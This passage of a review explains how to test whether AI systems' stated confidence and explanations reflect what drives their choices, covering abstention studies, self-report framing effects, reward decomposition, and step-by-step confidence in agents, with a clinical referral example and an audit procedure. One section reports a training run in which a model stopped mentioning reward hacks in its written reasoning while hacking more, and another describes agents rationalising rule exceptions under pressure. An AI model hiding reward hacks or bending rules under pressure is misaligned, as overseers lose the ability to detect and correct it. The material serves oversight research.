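An AI system can report its uncertainty accurately and still act without using it. A tester can check whether the uncertainty affected a choice by changing the uncertainty, or how harmful each possible mistake would be, and seeing whether the action changes as the explanation implies.

The clinic's system asks a specialist about patient B because its five models disagree and the review is worth more than its fee of 3. If that is the real reason, the system should treat B at once when all five models give 0.30, and also when the fee rises to 8, since the review saves only 7.5. It should still ask when the fee rises to 5. The expected-cost rule gives a list of such predictions:

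| Change | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Treat | Ask |
| All five models give 0.30 | Treat | Treat |
| All five models give 0.15 | Send home | Send home |
| Review fee rises to 5 | Treat | Ask |
| Review fee rises to 8 | Treat | Treat |
| Needless treatment costs 50 instead of 25 | Send home | Ask |
| Both mistakes cost a tenth as much, fee still 3 | Treat | Treat |
| Patient gets a new file number | Treat | Ask |

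The predictions that nothing will change matter as much as the others, because a system that switched to treating B after any edit to the record would get several rows right by accident.

If ordinary code applies the expected-cost rule, the system will pass the test unless the code has a bug. The test is more informative when a language model makes the choice, because the model can repeat 0.30, 100 and 25 in its explanation without having used them. Researchers have mostly studied a simpler version, in which a model answers a question or abstains.

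### Confidence and abstention in four phases

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen answer, corrected by temperature scaling, and also asked each model to rate its confidence. Neither measure could reflect a decision to abstain, because the models could not yet do so. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

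The second phase repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%. It abstained more often when its first-phase confidence had been low. A drop of 10 percentage points in confidence raised the probability of abstaining by about 12 points, and at about 77% confidence the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The researchers call this its implicit threshold, although the change from answering to abstaining was gradual. They also checked other possible causes, such as the question's difficulty, topic and wording, and how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

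To test for cause and effect, the third phase used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, because the researchers needed access to the model's internal state. They defined a confidence direction as the difference between the model's average internal state on questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and its average on questions where that preference was weak. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect if the model was attempting questions it would otherwise have skipped.

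A statistical analysis attributed about 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from abstention to the real answers, and about 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. The 67% figure needs some caution because the researchers measured the shift partly by the probability the model gave to the abstention option. The model abstains when that option has the highest probability, so the measure is close to the outcome it is meant to explain. The change from 66.5% to 7.0% does not depend on this analysis. But the steering direction came from a contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may include a general inclination to answer as well as confidence.

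In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold affected its choices about as much as its first-phase confidence did. But it didn't follow the instruction closely. The researchers fitted a formula for the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, which was roughly:

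threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

For a confidence of 80%, this gives an instructed threshold of 46%. At that threshold, GPT-4o abstained on about half the questions it was 80% confident about, although it should have answered all of them. At a threshold of 10%, it still abstained on 47% of questions. A random guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered every question.

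The results depended on how the prompts were worded. The second-phase prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o's 77% threshold might have been different without this wording. In the fourth phase, the prompt that worked on GPT-4o barely affected Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The study gives good evidence that confidence affects abstention when the model and prompt produce many abstentions, but it can't show how common sensible abstention is.

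### Raising the penalty for mistakes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stakes instead. In their test, RiskEval, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstention earns 0. If a model's confidence is c, the expected score from answering is c − λ(1 − c). Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero:

c > λ(1 − c)
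c(1 + λ) > λ
c > λ / (1 + λ)

The confidence threshold for answering is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for a penalty of 10, and about 0.99 for a penalty of 100. For a model with a confidence of 0.80 and a penalty of 10, answering has an expected score of 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.2, so the model should abstain. If the penalty were 1, the expected score would be 0.60, and the model should answer.

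The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties of up to 100 times the reward. The models almost never abstained, even though higher penalties should have made them abstain more often. Their stated confidence also stayed the same as the penalty rose, but this was correct, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the researchers compared each decision with the one implied by the model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, the two matched in 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Telling the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

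The researchers then replaced the models' decisions with ones made by applying the threshold to the models' stated confidence. To compare different penalties, they divided each score by 1 + λ. Replacing the decisions raised the average score on the same hard questions by 0.31 to 0.69 at penalties of 10 or more. Gemini 3 Flash's score, for example, rose from −0.517 to −0.169.

All ten models still scored below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. Most were far too confident for the rule to work well. Gemini 3 Flash had an average stated confidence of 89% and an expected calibration error of 0.50, so it cleared the threshold on many questions it got wrong. GPT-5-nano gained the most and reached −0.004, but its average confidence was only 51%, so the rule probably made it abstain on nearly everything. These gains show that the models answered too often, but they are weak evidence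 that the stated confidence was useful, since always abstaining would have scored higher.

The rule worked better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that the models found easier. Imposing it raised scores, averaged over all the penalties, by 0.02 to 0.16, and nine of the ten models then scored above zero.

Correcting a model's confidence before applying a threshold can help, but the correction has to suit the questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four small open models. Moon used questions with known answers to correct each model's P(True) score, then applied a threshold from outside the model. When the correction was fitted to the same kind of questions, a threshold of 0.5 let the models answer 46% of them with 71% accuracy. But when Moon fitted the correction to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another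 with a threshold of 0.75, the models scored worse than if they had never answered.

### Confidence and commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. A doctor who reads "I am 90% sure", however, will take it as information about whether the answer is right.

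In this experiment a model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstention. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting this choice and another for predicting whether the answer was right. Across eight models and four sets of questions, the AUROC of verbal confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. For token probabilities, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ.

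A gap like this could arise even if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence was below 70%, that confidence would predict its choices perfectly, however poorly it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that varied with token probabilities, which were the better guide to correctness in models that answer without written reasoning. If verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate, the remainder should have predicted nothing. It still predicted the model's choice in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. The median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing.

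The gap also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations that used reasoning models. The control is less convincing for these models because the token probability of a final answer doesn't reflect much of the uncertainty that builds up during the reasoning.

Kumaran also probed Gemma 4 31B's internal state just after its answer, before any mention of abstention. The probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Steering the model along a direction linked to verbal confidence changed how often it abstained. Kumaran claims only that the stated rating and the choice reflect a shared internal state, not that the rating causes the choice.

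"The model answered because it was confident" can therefore be a faithful explanation but a poor reason to believe the answer. Before a doctor relies on a stated confidence of 90%, the clinic has to check whether answers given with that confidence are correct about 90% of the time.

### Why the studies disagree

Kumaran and colleagues' four-phase study found that confidence drives abstention, while RiskEval found that models hardly abstain. These results are easier to reconcile given that the studies varied different things. In the second and third phases of the four-phase study, the stakes stayed fixed while confidence differed between questions or changed through steering. RiskEval kept the questions the same and varied the stakes. A model that always skips the questions it is least sure of, regardless of the stakes, would do well in the four-phase study but badly in RiskEval.

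The fourth phase did vary the decision rule, but its prompt gave the model much more help than RiskEval's. It stated the threshold as a percentage and told the model to rate its confidence and compare the two. RiskEval stated only the penalty, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence. RiskEval's prompt also asked the model to "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer rather than abstain.

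The confidence measures also differed. The 77% threshold applies to corrected token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, whereas RiskEval used uncorrected verbal confidence, mostly from newer models. Kumaran's later result suggests how both findings could be true, though no one has tested this explanation directly. If a model's inclination to stand by an answer forms along with the answer, that inclination can predict abstention well and still respond little to a penalty stated in the prompt.

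Moon's November 2026 experiment separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the threshold. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the twelve model versions abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise by then, but without the line the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise abstention. Two paraphrases of the 0.75 rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced 55%.

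Moon also checked individual questions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, unless the threshold changes its belief about the answer. Without the "I abstain" line, model versions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version broke it on 40%.

In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But the threshold had little effect when these two had to judge their own answers. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about three percentage points.

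Larger models have sometimes responded more to the stated threshold or penalty. Moon reports that Adam Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored higher by never answering. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which frontier models refused more as the penalty grew. Those models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value. So the flat response in RiskEval is not universal, and RiskEval's prompt may be partly responsible for it.

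RiskEval, the two Kumaran studies and Moon's experiment did not test any flagship model from late 2026. Their results depend so heavily on the model and the wording that they are a poor guide to how a newer model would behave. A clinic would have to test the model it plans to use.

### Reports that change with the framing

Models' reports about themselves can also change when nothing relevant has changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a task they could not complete because every submission returned a new error. Each model had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7 with every action. One tool was described as resetting the model's internal state and relieving strain, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete.

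After the models used this tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although no run succeeded. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller falls. The soothing description caused the effect even when the tool returned a neutral message. In two of the four models, the effect persisted after an instruction to ignore such language and report only on progress.

This is indirect evidence about uncertainty, because the models rated strain, not confidence. But the clinic could easily adapt the design by adding a tool called "confidence check" that returns no information about the patient, then seeing whether the model's stated confidence rises after it uses the tool. As Szeider points out, a rise could mean that the report does not reflect the model's internal state, or that it accurately reflects a state that the wording has changed. Either way, something other than evidence about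 the patient would have raised the stated confidence.

Steering experiments on Gemma show that its confidence ratings draw on an internal state that forms before anyone asks for a rating and is connected to what the model does next. So Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go too far, in the case of confidence, when they doubt in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models' explanations of their decisions are faithful at all. Their doubt rests partly on the claim that a language model has no access to the process that produced its output.

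Their objections to the usual tests of faithfulness are more persuasive. Those tests change part of the input and check whether the output changes. But a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also answer from memory instead of using the input, in which case deleting the evidence it cited changes nothing. Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision. A tester therefore needs to measure how much the model's choices vary for these reasons before attributing a change to the uncertainty or the stakes.

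### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but training can make that text less informative to a tester looking for the real reason for a choice.

Google examined a training run in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). It looked for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning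 caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run and not part of any production model.

The same thing could happen to expressions of doubt. A developer who penalised hesitant reasoning, perhaps to make a model more decisive, might get a model that was just as unsure but mentioned it less. Google's run did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to ask developers whether training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. If it did, reasoning that expresses no doubt is poor evidence that the model had none.

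Pressure during a task may also distort explanations. Jiang and Tang (2026) argue in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* that when an agent cannot reach its goal within the rules, its explanations shift from applying the rules to justifying exceptions. A clinic should include some test cases with a tight deadline or an unavailable specialist, because explanations that are accurate in easy cases may not be accurate under pressure.

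### An audit procedure

Suppose the clinic replaces its expected-cost code with a language model that reads the five estimates and the costs, chooses an action and explains it. An auditor who can run the model repeatedly, but cannot see inside it, could test the explanations like this:

1. Before running anything, write down what each explanation implies, as in the table of changes for A and B. Include changes that should reverse the action and changes that should not.
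2. Name every available action in the prompt, and write at least three versions of the prompt that mean the same thing. Run all the later tests on each version.
3. Ask for the model's probability and confidence in a separate run, before it sees the list of actions, so that the choice can't influence the figures.
4. Run each unchanged case about 20 times to see how often the action varies on its own. Then make changes that should not matter, such as a new file number or a different layout.
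5. Run some cases without asking for an explanation, to see whether the request itself changes the action.
6. Change the costs while keeping the patient's data fixed. Use several levels, and check each case for reversals. A model that asks for a review at a fee of 5 should also ask at a fee of 3.
7. Change the uncertainty while keeping the costs fixed. First change the five estimates, and then change the evidence behind them, for example by replacing a blurred scan with a sharp one.
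8. Add something that sounds reassuring but carries no information, such as the empty "confidence check", and see whether the stated confidence or the action changes.
9. Compare the model's total cost on past cases with the cost of always asking the specialist, and with the cost of applying the expected-cost rule to the model's own probabilities.

An auditor with access to the model's internal state can add a steering test to step 7. Steering is the most direct way to change the model's confidence without changing the prompt, but the test needs a comparison with steering in random directions at the same strength, because any large disturbance might change the action.

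The auditor should report separately how often the model asks for a review, whether its choices change with the costs and the probabilities, and which patients it refers. Moon recommends a similar breakdown for abstention, because a model can do well on one measure and fail another. For example, a model that refers every patient would look cautious without using its uncertainty.

For patient B, imagine that the model explains, "I asked for a review because the five models disagree and the review is worth its fee." Each row shows 20 runs:

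| Version of B's case | Runs in which the model asks for a review |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 |
| New file number | 17 |
| Review fee of 8 | 17 |
| All five models give 0.30 | 4 |

The disagreement clearly affected the choice, so the first half of the explanation passes. The second half fails because raising the fee above the value of the review affected the choice no more than changing the file number did. The auditor should tell the clinic that the model will probably keep requesting reviews that cost more than they save.

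A pass applies only to the cases and wordings tested. Moon trained one model to abstain according to a threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 the model answered only 1% of questions. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that share to at least 93%. The clinic should therefore repeat the audit whenever it changes the model or the prompt, even if the change seems trivial.

If the model doesn't properly account for how bad each outcome would be, the clinic can have it estimate only the probability and let ordinary code choose the action. The explanation of that choice will then be correct, because the code does take the severity of each outcome into account. But the clinic must first check the probabilities against its own past cases. The models tested in RiskEval were so overconfident on hard questions that, even with the right decision rule, they scored worse than if they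 had never answered.

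## Explaining one action in a long sequence

Suppose an AI agent handles patient B's referral. It finds B's latest scan, sends it to the specialist, reads the reply, and then treats B or sends B home. Each of these steps is harder to explain than a standalone decision. Sending the scan doesn't help B by itself, so the agent's reason for sending it depends on what it expects to happen later. The agent also sees only part of the situation. For example, a newer scan may be in another hospital's files. Mistakes can also affect later steps. If the agent attaches last year's scan, the specialist will assess the wrong image, and every later step may be a correct response to an answer based on that image.

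### Actions chosen for their later effects

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from trial and error which actions lead to good results. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative) and moves to a new state. The sum of its rewards is the return. The agent estimates a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the return it expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule for a common method, Q-learning:

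Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The number α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Each update moves the estimate towards the immediate reward plus the weighted value of the best next action, so the later effects of an action gradually become part of its Q-value.

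If we treat each cost for patient B as a negative reward and give later costs full weight, the Q-values are the clinic's expected costs with the sign reversed: −13 for asking the specialist, −17.5 for treating B at once and −30 for sending B home. An agent that said it chose to ask "because the Q-value was −13" would be reporting its real reason, but that number combines a fee with the expected costs of two kinds of medical mistake.

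### Splitting the expected reward by type

Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate. The designer divides the reward into types, and the agent learns one Q-value for each type. The agent still chooses the action with the best total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c

For B, the costs divide like this:

| Type of cost | Treat at once | Ask first | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
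| Missed disease | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Needless treatment | 17.5 | 4 | +13.5 |
| Review fee | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Total | 17.5 | 13 | +4.5 |

The review has a 0.6 chance of favouring the models that give 0.10. The agent then sends B home, at an expected cost of 10, which contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6. Otherwise the agent treats B, also at an expected cost of 10, which contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4.

The last column is what *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) calls a reward difference explanation. It explains why the agent asked for the review instead of treating B immediately. The agent asked because the review avoids enough needless treatment to outweigh its fee and a new risk of missing the disease. A doctor might not have expected that risk, since immediate treatment doesn't carry it.

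Designers have to split the reward before training, because they can't recover the parts from a single total afterwards. This need not harm learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that an agent in a driving simulation learned about as well with the reward split as without. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the expected reward by time instead of by type. For B, that would show a loss of 3 now and 10 later.

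*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a strategy game in which it gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. One group saw bars showing the expected reward of each type, one saw maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's estimates, one saw both, and one saw neither. Participants who saw the bars described the agent's reasoning better than those who didn't, but only the group with both bars and maps did significantly better than the group with neither. How well participants predicted the agent's next move varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time.

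The bars faithfully showed the estimates that the agent used, so they also exposed a fault in those estimates. The agent expected heavy losses from hitting its allies, even when it was about to attack an enemy and would almost never target an ally. It had learned to expect this in training, when it sometimes acted at random and did hit allies. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the bars.

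### Probability of success

Rewards mean little to someone who didn't design them. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, give the example of a robot that turns left because the Q-value of left is −0.181. They suggest that the robot instead report that turning left has a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal. They tried three ways to obtain such a figure in simulated robot tasks:

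- Store every action taken during training, and divide the number of times an action was part of a successful attempt by the number of times the robot took it.
- Learn the probability of success alongside the Q-value, which needs much less memory.
- Calculate it from the Q-value with a logarithmic formula, which needs no extra learning.

The last two gave results close to the first. But the first counts attempts from the whole of training, including early ones when the robot was still clumsy, so it can understate the trained robot's chances.

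A probability of success also ignores how bad each failure would be. Suppose success means that B ends up with the right action. Sending B home succeeds with probability 0.70 and treating B at once with probability 0.30, yet treating B at once has the lower expected cost. Asking first succeeds with probability 0.78 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6). "Asking has the best chance of success" would be true, but the system does not rank actions by their chance of success, since it ranks treating B at once above sending B home.

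### Comparing whole futures

An agent can show the sequences of events that might follow each action, instead of one number. Saulières describes one method that presents the best, worst and most probable sequences, and another that shows what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action.

If the agent asks about B, the most probable sequence, with a 54% chance, is that the review supports the low estimate and B goes home healthy, for a total cost of 3 (the fee). In the worst sequence, which has a 6% chance, B goes home sick and the total cost is 103. If the agent treats B at once, the total cost is at most 25. Asking is better on average, but its worst case is much worse, which neither the Q-values nor the reward types show.

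Researchers have done little work on explanations of this kind. Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 counts 176 that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain single actions, and 13 that explain sequences. Only 55 of the 238 explanation papers in the survey included a user study.

### EXPOSURE

The spread of possible costs is itself something to explain. For B, the variance of the cost is 600 if the agent asks first and about 131 if it treats at once. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, built a game-playing agent that can attribute this kind of variance to the things it sees. Let G be the return, O the full observation, and o the part of it that is visible. For an action a, the variance splits in two:

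Var(G | o, a) = Var( Q(O, a) | o ) + average of Var(G | O, a), given o

The first term, the observational part, measures how much the expected return depends on hidden features. The second, the inherent part, remains when the agent sees everything it can observe.

Suppose the system treats one of the clinic's 200 past patients who scored 0.30, without looking up the patient's hospital. The cost is 0 or 25, with a variance of 131.25. The expected cost is 21.25 for a patient from the lower-risk hospital and 11.875 for one from the higher-risk hospital, and the variance between these two figures is 21.1. This is the observational part of the total variance, which looking up the hospital would remove. The remaining 110.2 is the average variance among patients from the same hospital.

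EXPOSURE also measures belief uncertainty, the entropy of the hidden features. Since 60% of these patients came from one hospital and 40% from the other, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If both hospitals had the same rate of disease, the entropy would still be 0.97 bits, but the observational part would be zero.

The agent divides each quantity among the visible features with Shapley values, which require its predictions with different features hidden. The usual approach trains a separate network to make those predictions, so the explanation describes that network instead of the agent. EXPOSURE uses one network for both acting and explaining:

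1. During training, hide a random set of features in each observation.
2. An encoder turns the visible features into a belief about the whole situation. Training pushes this belief towards the one the agent would form if it saw everything.
3. From the belief, one part of the network predicts the mean and variance of the return, and another fills in the hidden features.
4. To act, the agent uses the belief from the full observation. To explain an action, it compares the beliefs it forms with different features hidden.

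Farhadyar and colleagues tested this on tic-tac-toe and on a four-by-four game of Minesweeper with three mines. These games are small enough to calculate exact Shapley values. In tic-tac-toe, the agent played against a random opponent and against a strong one that occasionally moved at random. The researchers then measured how closely the ranking of the board's cells matched the exact ranking, where 1 is a perfect match:

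| Game | Expected return | Inherent part | Belief uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Minesweeper | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

In tic-tac-toe, EXPOSURE's correlations for the observational part were 0.64 against the random opponent and 0.42 against the strong one, compared with 0.53 and 0.23 for the better of two alternative methods. EXPOSURE scored highest on every quantity that the alternatives could also explain, though its lead on expected return against the random opponent was only 0.67 to 0.66. In Minesweeper, it won 75.5% of its games, compared with 49.5% for the best alternative and 87.9% for perfect play.

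On one tic-tac-toe board, the opponent's weak move to an edge cell reduced the inherent uncertainty most, because it left less of the game in doubt. That is a sensible reason for confidence. But with a correlation of 0.42, the method often ranks cells in the wrong order, so users should not rely on small differences between them.

The researchers acknowledge that the split does not cover epistemic uncertainty, that a close match in rankings does not show that the beliefs or variances are calibrated, and that larger problems would need approximate Shapley values. The first limit matters most for a patient like B. An agent with little experience of a type of case could wrongly predict a small variance for it, and the explanation would not reveal the agent's inexperience. The word "inherent" can also mislead, because in Minesweeper it includes uncertainty about where the mines are, which is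 a matter of chance only from the agent's point of view.

### Why calibrated steps are not enough

Agents built on language models finish a task in many steps, such as searching, reading files and sending messages. Suppose a task succeeds only if all ten of its steps do, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that the task succeeds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

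An agent might run a ten-step task 100 times, with each step failing in five of the runs. If the same five runs fail at every step, the other 95 succeed, but if no run fails twice, only 50 succeed. A stated confidence of 0.95 at every step would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so calibration at each step does not determine how often the whole task succeeds. Conformal prediction has the same limitation. A method that guarantees 95% coverage separately at each of ten steps guarantees only 50% coverage for all ten together, unless the builder knows how the errors are related.

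Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give an exact formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 0.95, the result is 0.903 if ρ is 0 and 0.926 if ρ is 0.5. For longer tasks, the correct product uses conditional probabilities:

P(all succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

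Here q_t is the chance that step t succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded. An agent usually cannot tell whether the earlier steps succeeded. In B's referral, the agent might be 95% sure that it read the specialist's reply correctly without knowing that the reply concerned the wrong scan. The formula also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which is not true if the agent can notice a failure and try again.

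Multiplying an agent's stated confidence in each step can underestimate the chance that every step is correct if errors tend to occur together, or overestimate it if the agent is overconfident. For example, if an agent states 0.95 confidence at each of ten steps but is right only 90% of the time, the product is 0.60, while the true chance is 0.35 if the steps are independent.

### Stated confidence over up to 50 steps

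Lin and colleagues measured these effects in four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B carried out simulated household tasks with at most 50 steps. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that it would eventually complete the task. The researchers compared this probability with a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone.

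On the household tasks, the step number distinguished successful runs from failed ones much better than the stated probability did. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen3.5 and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the stated probability. Llama's 0.293 is below 0.5, which means it tended to state higher probabilities in runs that failed. The step number is informative here because easy tasks finish early, and runs still going near step 50 are mostly stuck.

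The questions gave a different result. Gemini's stated probabilities ranked runs better than the step number did, but they were much less well calibrated. For Qwen2.5, the two performed too similarly to tell reliably which was better. Stated confidence therefore has to be tested for each model and task to see whether it adds anything.

The researchers also calculated the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence:

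| Model and task | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household tasks | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household tasks | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were overconfident at late steps, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 predictions. Part of the drift occurs because the success rate among the remaining runs falls as successful runs finish, so an agent that keeps stating the same probability becomes overconfident.

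Pooling all the steps hid this pattern. Qwen2.5's calibration error over all steps was 0.125, a figure that averages early caution with later overconfidence. A standard correction fitted to the pooled data cut the error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, the same kind of correction brought the error below 0.001, but only by giving nearly every step the same probability.

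The household tasks also showed how early errors affect the rest of a run, because a built-in planner could check whether each step took the agent further from its goal. In runs that contained an error, the first one came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models' average confidence in that action was above 0.84. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but it completed the task in no more than 10% of them. Lin and colleagues conclude that recovering from the error used up the steps the agent needed to finish.

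Errors also tended to occur together. For Qwen3.5, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49.0%, but 62.2% of runs completed them without an error. Its stated confidence in single steps was too low throughout, while its forecast for the whole task was too high towards the end, so a builder has to check the two separately. These long runs came from two small models in one simulated environment, so the size of these gaps may not apply to stronger agents.

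### Estimating the reliability of a whole trajectory

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides a trajectory's total uncertainty by source. Measured as entropy, the total is the uncertainty in the initial request plus, for each step, the uncertainty in the agent's action and in what a tool or user returns. This division helps explain a decision because an agent hesitating between two specialists calls for a different response from one waiting on an unreliable database. But the total can be high for harmless reasons, such as a choice between two equally good actions. When Oh and colleagues averaged existing measures of action uncertainty over customer-service tasks, many performed close to chance, with AUROCs from 0.468 to 0.685.

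Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared three sources of confidence on completed trajectories from five models and four sets of tasks. They took the best-scoring variant from each source for each model and set of tasks, so these averages are optimistic:

| Source | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.628 |
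| The model's assessment of its own trajectory | One more pass over the transcript | 0.691 |
| Similar actions in repeated runs | Three more complete runs | 0.705 |

No source was reliable everywhere. For Qwen3.5-9B on telephone-support tasks, averaging one token-probability score over all the steps gave an AUROC of about 0.73, while taking the same score from the first step alone gave 0.23. A builder who combines the steps in the wrong way can therefore reverse the meaning of the score. Repeated runs are also impractical when actions have real effects, because an agent cannot send B's scan to the specialist three more times to see whether it would do the same thing.

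*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) presents a confidence estimate that a person can inspect. The method starts from the claim that the agent accomplished its task and splits it into smaller claims, each tied to evidence in the trajectory. It then estimates confidence in each of the smallest claims and combines the results. For B's referral, the claims might be that the agent chose the latest scan, that the specialist received it, and that the agent read the reply correctly. A doctor who saw low confidence in the first claim would know to check which scan the agent chose. The method needs only one run and no access to the model's internal state.

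Training can also improve the agent's own forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards the confidence an agent states at each step according to how well it predicts the final outcome. Like the Brier score, the scoring rule favours stating the true probability. The paper reports that this training turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of success or failure. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates a coding agent's chance of success from its internal states rather than its stated confidence.

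Even a good forecast of failure does not determine whether the agent should stop. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention, such as asking a person, at a given point in the trajectory:

advantage = expected value if the agent intervenes − expected value if it continues

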